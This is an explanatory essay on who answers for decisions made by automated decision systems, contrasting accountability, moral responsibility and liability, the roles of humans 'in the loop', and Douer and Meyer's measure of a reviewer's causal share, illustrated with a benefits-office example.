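# Accountability of human overseers in automated decision systems

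## Who answers for a decision: accountability, responsibility and liability

An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions about people or actions. Some apply rules written by programmers, and others apply patterns extracted from past cases. Banks use them to grade loan applicants, employers to sort job candidates, and governments to check benefit claims. Organisations often assign a person, called an overseer, to check, correct or stop the software, and laws increasingly require them to do so. An overseer who looks at individual decisions is called a reviewer. Lawyers, philosophers and scholars of public administration have asked whether overseers can answer for what the software decides, and to whom, but they often use the same words to mean different things.

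Suppose a benefits office buys a program that compares what claimants declare with wage records and flags claims that look ineligible. An employee opens each flagged claim and confirms the refusal before a letter goes out. One day the program credits a claimant with the wages of another man of the same name. The employee confirms the refusal, and the claimant cannot pay his rent. She confirmed it, but her manager set the pace of her work, the office (the deployer) chose the program, and a software company (the provider) built it. Who answers for the refusal?

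### An account owed to somebody

The word "accountability" is used loosely, partly because almost everyone approves of it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of how to hold European institutions to account, Mark Bovens found people using it for everything from transparency to courteous service. He defined it more narrowly, as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a boss. The forum can question the actor and judge the answer, and the actor may face consequences.

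Bovens's definition excludes several practices that offices often offer in place of accountability. Publishing the program's error rate on the benefits office's website is transparency, which may help a forum later but does not require anyone to justify anything. If the office consults claimants before buying the program, they take part in making policy, whereas accountability in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct. A manager who orders the employee to slow down controls her but does not call her to account, because the order does not require her to explain anything.

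Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, and some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, since without it the actor is only supplying information. He prefers the looser word "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against public bodies, often has no power to punish and still gets people their money back. He also counts bad publicity as a consequence.

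Several forums could take up the wrong refusal. A member of parliament could question the minister, a court could review the decision, and an ombudsman or audit office could investigate. Doctors and engineers answer to professional tribunals, but a benefits clerk normally would not. Claimants' associations can also demand an explanation, but Bovens doubts that such groups always count as forums, since many cannot pass judgement or impose consequences. Each body applies its own standard, so an auditor may be satisfied because the program saves money while a court finds the refusal unlawful.

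A forum can find it difficult to identify the actor. Bovens, following the political theorist Dennis Thompson, calls this the problem of many hands: so many people handle a decision that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. He describes four ways around it. A forum can treat the whole organisation as the actor, as courts often do, because this saves them from working out which official met what criteria for responsibility. It can start at the top, blaming the minister or director and leaving superiors to deal with the staff internally. It can pick any member to answer for everyone, which Bovens thinks suits little beyond small bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each official on his or her own contribution. He considers this last approach the fairest for punishment, but it is also the one that requires the forum to work out who did what.

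In the benefits office example, these strategies differ on who should answer for the decision. A court would probably choose the office, while a newspaper might choose the director and the director might choose the employee.

### When blame fits

Whether anyone deserves blame is a separate matter. A person is morally responsible for something if she is a fitting target of praise or blame for it. In ordinary speech, "responsible" can also refer to duty or cause. The employee is "responsible for" checking flagged claims because that is her duty, and her click is responsible for the letter because it caused it. Neither the duty nor the causal role makes her blameworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. Blaming her looks wrong even though she caused the explosion.

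Philosophical accounts of moral responsibility differ widely, but most share at least three conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). The person must have a causal connection to the outcome and some control over it. She must know, and be able to consider, the possible consequences of her action. She must also be free to act without compulsion.

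On paper, the employee meets the causal condition, because the letter would not go out without her click. Her freedom depends on how the office runs. She has a real choice if she can send a doubtful claim to a colleague for investigation and nobody holds it against her, but almost none if the screen offers only a confirm button. The knowledge condition is harder to assess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) divides it into awareness of four things: what one is doing, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives to it. The employee knows that she is refusing a claim and that refusals hurt people, but she does not know that this man qualifies, which is what would make her refusal wrong.

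Ignorance usually excuses a person unless it is their own fault. The philosopher Holly Smith calls the earlier act or omission that leaves someone ignorant a "benighting act". Suppose the wage record showed a different date of birth, and the employee had been trained to open the record and could do so with one click. Not opening it would be a benighting act. If the office had never given her access to the record, her ignorance would be the office's doing.

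Michael Zimmerman and others argue further that if blame requires awareness, the reviewer is to blame for skipping the record only if she knew, as she skipped it, that she was doing wrong. Often she will not have known, so we must look for an earlier act that she knew was wrong, and there may not be one. Their opponents reply with cases such as the babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy and feeds her the wrong food. Most people would blame the babysitter even though the danger never crossed her mind at that moment. If blame requires awareness, a tired reviewer who never thought about dates of birth has an excuse, but on the opponents' view she may not, provided she already knew that different people can share a name.

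Working with machines can gradually weaken this knowledge. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients, three of whom eventually died. One operator testified that she had grown used to the machine's many cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety, and she missed one that mattered. The investigators Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner also found software errors, inadequate testing and poor follow-up of accident reports, and concluded that it was hard to blame any single person. When nobody seems to meet the conditions for responsibility, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

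### Who pays

Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. It serves a different purpose from blame, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computing and Moral Responsibility* describe legal analyses as a way to assess liability and compensate people who have suffered harm. A person or firm can therefore be liable without having done anything wrong. For example, Trystan Goetze's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, describes Helen Nissenbaum's proposal in the 1990s to hold software developers strictly liable. Her model was manufacturers of hazardous materials, who can owe compensation for harm even when they made no mistake.

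Organisations can also be liable, so a court need not find a guilty official. When Bovens wrote, most Western countries accepted that corporate bodies could be liable in civil, administrative and criminal law, but most European countries exempted public bodies from at least some criminal liability. Only Norway, Denmark and Ireland accepted criminal liability for both central and local government. Our claimant might therefore win money from the office in a country where prosecutors could not charge it.

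### How the three come apart

In one possible outcome of the wrong refusal, a newspaper reports the case and the office gives the employee a written warning to show that it has acted. She has then faced a forum, her manager, and suffered a consequence. But she had forty seconds for each claim and no access to the wage record, so she did not know the refusal was wrong and could not have found out. On most accounts, she is therefore not to blame.

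The claimant could instead sue, and the office's lawyers could settle by paying him what he lost plus something more, without admitting anything. The office would then have met its liability without anyone explaining the decision. The claimant would never hear about the other man's wages, and the program might go on making the same match.

Conversely, a parliamentary committee might question the director for a whole day, get a full explanation and end her career, while the claimant receives no money. An employee who noticed the mismatch and confirmed the decision out of spite would be to blame even if no forum ever heard of it.

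*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an organisation remains accountable for decisions its human reviewers approve, though offices sometimes act as though approval made the reviewer answerable instead. In the book's example, a lender's software proposes freezing accounts, and one person reviews three hundred proposals a day. The book treats the reviewer as a control that the lender has to put in place, and concludes that the lender still answers for the frozen accounts because data-protection law places accountability on it and leaves it there. This is a persuasive reading of the statutes, but according to the book, no court has yet divided responsibility between an organisation that runs such software and the person who reviews its proposals.

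### In the loop, on the loop, out of it

How much an overseer could answer for depends partly on her role in the decision process. A person is usually said to be "in the loop" if she takes part in each decision, "on the loop" if she supervises from outside, and "out of the loop" if she does neither. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) replace this vague metaphor with a causal test. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without her. She is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and she can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

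The benefits office could replace its gate with a switch by changing one rule, so that refusal letters go out at five o'clock unless the employee has stopped them. The screen and the staff could stay the same. An older and influential scale of automation, by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, puts these two designs on neighbouring steps, one where the computer acts if a human approves and one where the human has a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux see that small step as a change in kind, because an employee who does nothing would now let every refusal through instead of none.

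Supervision from outside also varies in its timing. A person can watch decisions as they happen and step in at once, read the records afterwards and change how the system treats later cases, or set limits in advance, for instance by forbidding the program to refuse anyone because of their name alone. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who reviewed records afterwards for three months. Each week the tutors read at least five anonymised conversations between students and an AI learning assistant and wrote feedback on the assistant's behaviour. The lecturer used that feedback only once to update the assistant, and the tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered. Eight people on one course cannot represent all overseers, but someone in that position would understandably struggle to answer for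 what the assistant told a particular student.

If the office let the program send refusals with nobody monitoring it or able to intervene, its staff would be out of the loop. A forum could still question people about their choice of program and thresholds, but explaining why this claimant lost his money would require reconstructing what the program did.

On the causal test, a person whose sign-off is required is always in the loop, however mechanically she gives it. Baum and Laux conclude that an employee who clicks "approve" on everything is in the loop but provides no oversight, because oversight in their sense requires that she be prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system and intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. Everyday usage is looser and would still call her an overseer. A well-prepared supervisor who can intervene but whose approval isn't required may protect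 claimants better than a bored one who must approve every decision. The causal test therefore establishes that the employee was part of the decision, but not whether she knew enough, or was free enough, to be to blame for it.

### Why anyone wants a person there

Legal writers have identified as many as nine roles for a human in the loop. Three reasons for including a human matter most in determining who answers for a decision.

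The most obvious reason to have a person check the software's decisions is that people catch errors. An attentive employee might notice that the wages recorded for a claimant belong to a man twenty years older. According to Faas and colleagues, overseers can do this only if they know enough about the system, can affect what it does, can keep their attention on the task and care about doing it. This reason would also no longer hold if the software made fewer mistakes than the staff who check it.

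Respect for the affected person does not depend on accuracy in the same way. Goetze gives the example of a student who applies for a loan in person. A human adviser can hear that the applicant is a student and remember an offer for people without a credit history, whereas a program with no field for student status cannot use that fact. The applicant can also ask the adviser for reasons, tell her they are bad, and complain to her supervisor. Goetze adds that human advisers can be biased and make mistakes, so the argument for having one is that she can listen and reply, whether or not she decides better. That argument is weak in the benefits office, where the employee confirms refusals on a screen and never speaks to the claimant.

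The remaining reason is to have somebody to hold to account, and people who give it like to cite a page said to come from IBM. Its text is "A computer can never be held accountable", followed by the conclusion that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image to a February 2017 post by a Twitter user who dated the page to an internal IBM training in 1979. Someone had found it among their father's work papers, and a flood destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's corporate archive searched for it several times without success, though branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. IBM's own website nevertheless prints the line in an article by Bonderud, *AI decision-making* (2025), with the credit "IBM Training Manual, 1979". The page may well be genuine, but the date rests on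 the word of the person who posted it.

The first half of the statement is consistent with Bovens's definition. A program can print out reasons, but it has no obligation to give them to anyone, and a fine or a reprimand means nothing to it. The second half does not follow, because it assumes that whoever makes a decision must also answer for it, and the actor in Bovens's definition can be an organisation. A court can require the benefits office to justify a refusal that no employee saw. The office then needs somebody who can find out why the program refused the claim and whether the refusal was right, and a person who clicked "confirm" after forty seconds may be no help with either.

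The reasons for having a human overseer can conflict. In safety-critical systems, according to *Don't blame me* (2026), restricting what an overseer is free to do can prevent accidents, but it also weakens the causal link between her actions and the outcome, on which her moral responsibility rests. The benefits office, for example, could have its program block every refusal in which the dates of birth differ, whatever the employee thinks. The claimant with the common name would keep his rent money, but the employee would have less control over each claim and so less responsibility for it.

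## The human in the loop as a role anyone could fill

A benefits office that gives an employee forty seconds to review each claim would comply with a law requiring a human to review every refusal, and it would still comply if anyone else did her job. Critics of such laws argue that rules commonly call for "a human" without specifying who, with what knowledge and power, or for what purpose. What a person adds to a decision depends on those details, so a person's presence does not show that anyone can answer for the decision.

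Reviewers may still be useful, and somebody may well be able to answer for a reviewed decision. The critics claim only that a court or an auditor cannot infer either from the fact that a review took place.

Few people would dispute the premise about what a person adds, but the premise about rules is only partly true. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article, draws on Ben Green's collection of more than forty policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government. Some forbid decisions made "solely" by an algorithm, some stress human discretion, and some require oversight to be "meaningful". The 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act would have let an organisation act on certain biometric identifications once at least two people had confirmed them, without specifying anything else about those people. But a Colorado law on facial recognition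 requires reviewers to have training and the authority to change the decision, and the AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 requires the two people to have competence, training and authority. Legislators can evidently require knowledge and authority when they want to, but according to Crootof and colleagues, they rarely specify what the person is there to do.

### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "human in the loop" is vague partly because several fields used it for different jobs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to aviation, where the person has to prevent unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where the system learns from the person's responses.

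In control engineering, the human operator was literally in a loop. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, point to a diagram by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and his co-authors that may be one of the earliest to show this. In the diagram, a sensor sends readings to a controller, which sends instructions to a motor or other actuator. The circuit extends to a human operator, who receives information and sends instructions back, and who can monitor the machine, operate it or reprogram it.

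Research on cockpits and other automated systems used the word more loosely. When Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris wrote in 1995 about poor "out-of-the-loop" performance, they mainly meant, as Wilson and colleagues interpret them, that operators had lost track of what was going on. This is close to the everyday sense in which an office keeps a colleague in the loop by copying her into emails, so that she knows what is happening but normally isn't expected to do anything about it.

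With weapons, the issue is who decides to use force, and here too the answer depends on where one draws the loop. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed that any definition of autonomous weapons should focus on the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. Crootof and colleagues point out that this leaves out the people who build, train and use systems that only recommend targets, though their work can also get people killed.

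In active learning, a machine learning method, a program repeatedly selects the examples it classifies with the least confidence for a person to label, and the labels improve its later classifications. Wilson and colleagues accept calling this a loop, but add that such loops are not designed to provide oversight. The person labelling examples may not know what the finished system will decide, or about whom.

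A pilot, a commander and a labeller need different skills and powers, so a software company that advertises "a human in the loop" tells the benefits office very little about what the job requires. Mitchell and colleagues think the three jobs have merged in AI agents, programs that carry out many steps with little direction. The user of an agent has to prevent harm and approve actions, and her responses can become training data. The same could happen in the benefits office if the software company retrained its program on the office's confirmed refusals. The employee's confirmation of a match to the wrong man's wages would then count as evidence that the match was right. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a feedback loop of this kind could arise in agents, but theirs is a position paper, not an experiment.

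### Nine jobs for one person

Crootof and colleagues define a human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm. They deliberately don't require that the person be effective, because the laws they study often put people into decision processes without making sure that they can do anything there. They also consider the definition misleading because, although it reflects how lawmakers think, it leaves out everyone who shaped the system earlier. Whether a system has a human in the loop also depends on how its task is defined. A lift has none if its task is to move between floors, but it has one if the task includes choosing the floor. In the benefits office, the definition covers the employee but not the programmer who decided that a shared name was enough for a match.

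They then list nine roles that lawmakers might have in mind, and note that one person often fills several.

Some of the roles concern how well the system works. In a corrective role, a person fixes bad outputs. She may catch plain mistakes, as Michigan hoped when it settled a lawsuit over its unemployment software by agreeing to involve a human in every fraud finding. An audit had found that 93 per cent of the software's fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a human had reviewed. The reviewers may not account for all of that improvement, because the two groups of cases may have differed. She may also adapt a sound general answer to an unusual case, like a doctor who knows that a patient is a Jehovah's Witness and will refuse the blood transfusion assumed in a risk calculator's estimate. Or she may look for bias, for example by checking facial recognition matches because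 the software makes more mistakes with Black women than with white men.

In a resilience role, the person takes over when the machine fails, as a pilot does when the autopilot puts the plane into a dive. In a friction role, the person is useful because she slows the system down. Regulators could restrain high-frequency trading, for example, by requiring a person to approve each trade.

Other roles serve the people affected by the decision. A person in a justificatory role gives reasons, so that a prisoner refused parole can decide whether to accept the refusal or contest it. If the person giving reasons doesn't understand how the software reached its result, she can only make them up afterwards. A dignitary role rests on the idea that letting a machine judge a serious matter treats the person being judged as an object. Some writers think a human decision-maker solves this problem just by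 being human, while others think she has to listen or take circumstances into account. An interface role is more modest. For example, a tax adviser types a client's details into a program and explains the result.

A person can also be in the loop for the organisation's or the regulator's sake. In an accountability role, she answers for the decision, like a doctor who consults diagnostic software but keeps the final say. Crootof and colleagues accept this where the person has the power, information, judgement and time to decide. Otherwise she may only absorb liability, or become what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, who takes the blame to protect the system. In a stand-in role, her presence merely shows that somebody has done something about the dangers of automation. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop serve this purpose. A "warm body" role protects her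 job. They cite the American Medical Association's preference for the term "augmented intelligence", which presents software as an aid to doctors rather than a replacement. Protecting these jobs harms patients if the doctors who keep them make more mistakes than the software.

Crootof and colleagues mention that roles may conflict, as they could in the benefits office. Suppose the newspaper story alarms the director, and she slows refusals by requiring the employee to spend ten minutes on each flagged claim. At forty seconds a claim, the employee got through 540 in a six-hour day, and now she gets through 36. If claimants keep their payments until she confirms a refusal, the delay protects them. But the director also gives her the job of correcting wrong refusals, and complaints join the same queue. The man with the common name, who has already lost his payments, now waits behind people who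 are still receiving theirs, so the longer she spends on each flagged claim, the longer he goes without money for rent.

Two queues or two people would solve this, but a director who has asked only for "a human" has no reason to notice that she wants two different things.

Explaining decisions can also get in the way of correcting them. A 2021 study that Crootof and colleagues cite found that people considered a legal decision less legitimate the more AI was involved in it. An office might therefore have a friendly employee deliver refusals so that claimants accept them more easily. If the office judges her by how few claimants appeal, she will do best by persuading them to accept refusals, including wrong ones.

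### The MABA-MABA trap

Lawmakers who have a purpose in mind for the human in the loop often start by comparing the strengths of people and machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts made such a comparison for air traffic control, listing what humans excel at and what machines excel at. Later writers called the approach MABA-MABA, for "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Machines are good at repetitive work and people are good at improvising, so it seems sensible to have the machine do the routine work and a person handle anything unusual.

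Crootof and colleagues accept that lists of what humans and machines each do well contain some truth. The trap, they argue, is to assume that a system combining the two will have the strengths of both and no new weaknesses. A person who works with a machine does a different job than she did before, under conditions that the machine partly sets.

After mechanical failures at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, an instrument showed a valve as closed when it was open, and no instrument showed whether water still covered the reactor core. Staff took steps that uncovered the core, and the reactor partially melted down. In line with the list, the plant had people in place to handle the unexpected, but they could improvise only from what the instruments showed.

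The division of labour can also fail because of timing. American safety investigators found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had handed control back to the driver less than a second before the first impact. A human may well be better than software at dealing with strange debris on the road, but not with less than a second to react.

The software in the benefits office can compare thousands of wage records in minutes, while the employee knows from experience that two people can share a name, so in theory they complement each other. But she learned to recognise false matches by investigating claims, before the program arrived. Now she confirms refusals, which gives her little practice in investigating and requires steady vigilance, something people are poor at. A new employee who has only ever confirmed refusals may never learn to recognise a false match. Crootof and colleagues cite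 research on this "skill fade", along with the tendency to defer to machines and the awkwardness of asking people to monitor a system that an organisation bought because it outperforms them.

Wilson and colleagues cite a broader survey by Vaccaro and co-authors, covering more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. On average, the combinations did worse than the better of the two alone, with losses on decision tasks and gains on creative ones. They also tended to lose performance where the AI was better than the person and gain where it was not, so better software could make a reviewer's involvement more harmful. But a combination can fall short of the better partner and still beat the other, and an office whose software is worse than its staff might gain from pairing them. The survey undermines the assumption that adding a person always helps, but leaves open whether it would help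 in a given office.

Crootof and colleagues take no position on whether a human or an algorithm should make any particular decision. They recommend that lawmakers regulate the whole system of people and machines, as they already do with railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices.

### Part of the process and critic of it

Baum and Laux point out that one person can be both a gate, whose input the process needs, and a switch, who can correct the process from outside. In their example of a self-driving car, the driver has to confirm each lane change. The car chooses its own route around traffic, but she can override it. Emergency braking happens too fast for her to intervene, though she may be able to set its sensitivity in advance. Whether the car has a human in the loop therefore depends on which decision one means.

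An employee who corrects an automated system from outside may do her job well without intervening. If she could only block a refusal or let it through, a refusal that she read and allowed would go out exactly as it would have without her. Baum and Laux argue that her watching still matters, because she would have stopped a defective refusal. A forum could fairly ask her why she allowed this one, but only if she had been watching and knew what a defect looked like. The system's records would not show whether she had been watching.

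Baum and Laux worry most about a person who must both run and oversee a process. The employee has to keep the letters going out, and each doubt she raises holds up her own work. Her knowledge of the claims helps, but she may lose the critical distance that an overseer needs. Their main remedy is to spread oversight across levels. The office could ask someone outside the queue to take fifty confirmed refusals a month and check the wage records behind them. He might notice that the program keeps confusing people with the same name, a pattern that is hard to see one claim at a time. He would need access to payroll data and some skill with samples, while the employee needs to know how to read a single claim. Baum and Laux also suggest designing the software to show where the reviewer's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. They concede that neither remedy removes the tension between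 the two roles.

### Humanwashing

Wilson and colleagues think the phrase "human in the loop" does harm. They call its misuse "humanwashing", after "greenwashing", where a company uses language to look kinder to the environment than it is. They start from Sheridan's control loop, in which the operator's instructions returned to the machine she was watching. Most software that decides about people has no such return path. Data come in from many places, a decision goes out to a claimant, and usually nothing comes back. Calling the employee "in the loop" therefore suggests that she has an operator's control, which she may not have. The phrase reassures people, so sellers and officials can use it without saying what the person does or whether her work improves the outcome.

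Lawmakers have given organisations reasons to say that their systems have a human in the loop. Under EU data protection law, some safeguards apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Wilson and colleagues say that a proposed EU directive on liability for AI, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, and so encouraged companies to say they had a human in the loop without being any more explicit. An organisation could therefore benefit legally from including a person who contributes nothing.

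The claim that decision systems have no loop goes too far. The benefits office could build one by sending the result of every successful appeal back to the software company, which would then have to correct the rule that caused the error. The office has chosen not to do this, so the claimant can win his appeal and the program can make the same match next month. Wilson and colleagues also do not count the organisations that have used the phrase "human in the loop" to mislead. They propose surveys and fieldwork to find out what people "in the loop" do, which suggests that they consider the evidence thin. A director may also advertise human review because she believes in it, in which case "washing" seems too harsh a word.

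Their practical advice holds up better. Anyone who meets the phrase "human in the loop" should ask whether the person helps train the system or takes part in its decisions. If she takes part in decisions, the next questions are what effect she has and what evidence there is for it. The director could answer the last question by testing her own office.

### Replacing the reviewer

Suppose only the reviewer changes. The employee falls ill, and a colleague with ten years in fraud investigation takes over her queue. The colleague knows that wage records of people with the same name get mixed up, but she still has forty seconds for each claim, no access to the wage record and a screen whose only button is "confirm". She sees a man's name, a sum of money and the word "ineligible". Nothing on the screen shows that his wage record was mixed up with someone else's. Refusing on general suspicion would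 mean refusing every claim, so she confirms. The next day, a temp who has never seen a wage record takes over and confirms the same kind of decision a little faster.

The claimant would have received the same letter from the employee, the colleague or the temp. If his lawyer asked why the office had refused him, each could say only that the program had flagged him. All three were in the loop, but a forum seeking an explanation would have to ask the people who designed the screen and set the pace.

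Suppose the office lets reviewers open the wage record and send claims to an investigator, and allows five minutes per claim. The colleague notices that the man in the record is twenty years older than the claimant, and refers the claim for investigation. The temp opens the same record, sees the name he expected and confirms the refusal. Either review would satisfy a law that requires human review, but the claimant keeps his rent money only if the colleague reviews his claim. She could explain her decision to a tribunal. The temp could describe what he did, but the tribunal would learn more by asking his manager why an untrained person was handling refusals.

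The colleague can lose this advantage if the office counts each referral against her targets. She still notices the date of birth, but on a busy Friday she may not refer the case.

This supports and refines the critics' premise that a person's contribution depends on who she is and what she can do. Experience did not help reviewers who lacked access to the record, and access gave little help to those without experience. An office therefore cannot fix its review through training or a better screen alone. Faas and colleagues would add attention and motivation to the requirements. What an organisation must provide before it may fairly hold a reviewer to account is a broader question.

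Swapping reviewers can be a misleading test if nobody also checks what would happen without one. In a well-run office, the employee, the colleague and a properly trained temp might all send the claim for investigation, and someone who looked only for differences between them might conclude that having a reviewer made no difference. The director could avoid this mistake by taking a hundred closed claims, ten of them known to be wrong matches, and giving them to experienced staff and to temps. She would compare both groups with a rule that confirms everything and so catches none of the ten. If her staff catch none either, they are not correcting errors. If they catch eight but also refer half of the sound refusals, the review improves accuracy but causes delays.

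Even this would test only the corrective role. An employee who missed all ten might still be good at listening to claimants or explaining the rules to them, and the director would need other evidence to judge that.

### Weber's interchangeable official

There is a respectable argument for making officials interchangeable. In *Economy and Society* (published in 1922, after his death), the German sociologist Max Weber described modern administration as a system of offices rather than persons. Officials follow general rules, work within a defined area of competence, keep written files and set aside their likes and dislikes. This protects the public, because a claimant's benefits should not depend on a clerk's kindness or mood.

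Human judgement does vary for reasons unrelated to the case. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan, who found that juvenile court judges gave harsher sentences, on average, in the week after the local university unexpectedly lost a football game. Critics who want more to depend on who reviews a claim seem to be inviting more decisions like these.

Weber did not think that just anyone could fill an office. His officials obtain their posts through technical qualifications, often established by examination, and have the powers their posts require. On his account, an experienced colleague can replace an employee if both have the required training, but a temp without it cannot. Critics of "a human in the loop" likewise want rules that specify the role's qualifications and powers. Under such rules, it need not matter which qualified person holds the role.

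One of Weber's officials can answer for a predecessor's decision because the predecessor recorded the grounds in a written file. In the benefits office, the claimant's file contains a time and a staff number. If the employee leaves, her successor can find out who clicked and when, but not why the office refused the claim, and the employee had no reasons of her own to record. The office can replace one reviewer with another, but the new reviewer cannot answer for the old one's decisions.

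Weber's model leaves the critics with a difficulty about unusual cases. Suppose a claimant went over the earnings limit for one week because his employer had paid two weeks' wages together. One reviewer might overlook it as an accident of the calendar, while another, equally well trained, might apply the limit as written. If the office lets reviewers make exceptions, the result will sometimes depend on which reviewer the claimant gets, but if it forbids exceptions, it loses the situational judgement for which it may have wanted a person. The office could reduce the problem by writing a rule about late wages once it has seen a few such cases, but some cases will always fall outside the rules. In those cases the claimant is better protected if the reviewer has to write down why she made or refused an exception, so that a colleague, an appeal body or a court can disagree with her.

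## How much of the decision is the reviewer's own

Replacing the employee with a colleague or a temp shows whether it matters who reviews a claim, but not how much any reviewer adds to what the program has already decided. Her job description doesn't show that either, because it only lists her duties.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) distinguishes role responsibility, the duties an organisation gives a person, from causal responsibility, what the person's actions contributed to the outcome. A benefits office can give an employee a duty by memo, but her contribution to a decision also depends on how good the program is, what she can find out for herself and which claims come in.

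A reviewer may contribute less to a decision than her duty requires because she lacks authority, as when her screen has only a confirm button. This may also happen when she has all the authority she needs, because if the program is nearly always right and she has no information beyond what it uses, she will hardly ever have a reason to change a result.

Courts sometimes need to know how much a party contributed to a harm. Douer and Meyer (2023) explain in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* that when a civil court finds one explanation of a harm slightly more probable than the other, it will generally treat that explanation as certain and award damages in full or not at all. Under the doctrine of comparative responsibility, the court instead divides the damages in proportion to each party's contribution. A judge who wanted to divide the cost of the wrong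 refusal between the office and the software company would need some idea of how much each contributed.

One way to measure a person's share of a decision is to ask how close she came to determining the outcome. In a model that Douer and Meyer describe, her share is 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before her own action decided the outcome. The employee's click decided the wrong refusal as things stood, so N is zero and her share is 1. The program's flag was also decisive, so its share is 1 too, and the shares add up to more than 1. If three reviewers had all voted to refuse the claim, one of them would have had to switch before either of the other votes became decisive, so each would have a share of a half. Douer and Meyer think this model is of little use to designers, because it starts from known actions and a known outcome, while a designer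 wants to know what a reviewer will contribute on average to future claims.

### Douer and Meyer's measure

Their own measure starts from entropy, which expresses uncertainty in information theory. If the question is whether the office refused a particular claim, the entropy is 0 bits when the answer is certain and 1 bit when refusal and payment are equally likely. When refusal has probability p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

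Now tell the guesser whether the program flagged the claim. If all the uncertainty disappears, the program settled the outcome and the reviewer added nothing. If the guesser is no better off, the outcome owed nothing to the program. The human share is the fraction of the uncertainty that remains:

share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Here Y is the program's output and Z is the outcome. H(Z) is the initial uncertainty about the outcome, and H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty left once the guesser knows the program's output.

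Suppose the program checks 1,000 claims and flags 300. The employee clears 15 of the flagged claims and refuses 5 that the program had let through, so the office refuses 290 claims and pays 710. The guesser starts with 0.87 bits of uncertainty. The office refused 285 of the 300 flagged claims, which leaves 0.29 bits, and 5 of the 700 others, which leaves 0.06 bits. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.13 bits. Dividing 0.13 by 0.87 gives the employee a share of about 0.15.

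She changed 20 outcomes in 1,000, or 2 per cent. Her share is larger, at 15 per cent, because rare events count for more in the entropy formula and she rarely departs from the program. It does not mean that she caused 15 per cent of the refusals.

Her share also doesn't reflect any checking that leads her to agree with the program. If she opened all 300 wage records and found that the program had been right every time, she would confirm every refusal and her share would be zero, the same as that of a temp who confirmed them all without looking. Douer and Meyer find that a person in the loop (a gate) and a person on the loop (a switch) can have the same share too. If the same letters go out, the formula gives the same result whether the employee sends them with a click or by not stopping them. Their model leaves out time, though, and an employee who has to stop letters before five o'clock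 may not stop the same ones.

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a hypothetical weapon that identifies targets and whose operator can authorise or abort every attack. They assumed an ideal operator, who knows how reliable the machine is and weighs its classification perfectly against her own. Her share of the decision falls as the machine gets better at telling targets from other objects, and rises as she gets better at it. When the machine is more than twice as good as she is, her share is below 20 per cent, even though she still has the final say over every attack. Douer and Meyer conclude that a policy of keeping a human in the loop can be misleading and futile.

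### Testing the measure on students

People may not behave like the ideal operator. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, had 60 students at Tel Aviv University act as factory quality inspectors. On each trial, a student saw a rectangle representing an item. Defective items tended to have longer rectangles than good ones, but the lengths overlapped, so a student could never be sure. A red or green light showed whether a classification system had classified the item as good or defective, and the student then accepted or rejected it. Students gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

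Half the students had rectangles that were fairly easy to tell apart, and half had harder ones. Every student worked with two systems, one right 87 per cent of the time and the other 69 per cent. They did 100 trials with each system, the first 50 mainly for practice. The table compares the students' average share of the decision in each condition with an ideal student's share.

| Student's task | System | Ideal share | Measured share |
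|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The model predicted the pattern well, except for the students with the hard task and the accurate system. These students took on almost four times the ideal share of the decision because they overestimated their own ability. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light, so in this condition a larger human share meant worse decisions.

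A second experiment, in which 30 other students all did the hard task, gave almost the same result: their share of the decision was 43 per cent, where the ideal was 12. These students also used a system that was just as good at telling items apart but was set to miss almost no defective items. It showed red on four trials out of five, and only about half of the red items were defective. The students relied on it much less, and their share rose to 85 per cent, against an ideal of 73. Something similar could happen in the benefits office if the software company set the program to catch every overpayment. It would flag so many sound claims that a sensible reviewer would want to judge them herself, which she could not do in forty seconds.

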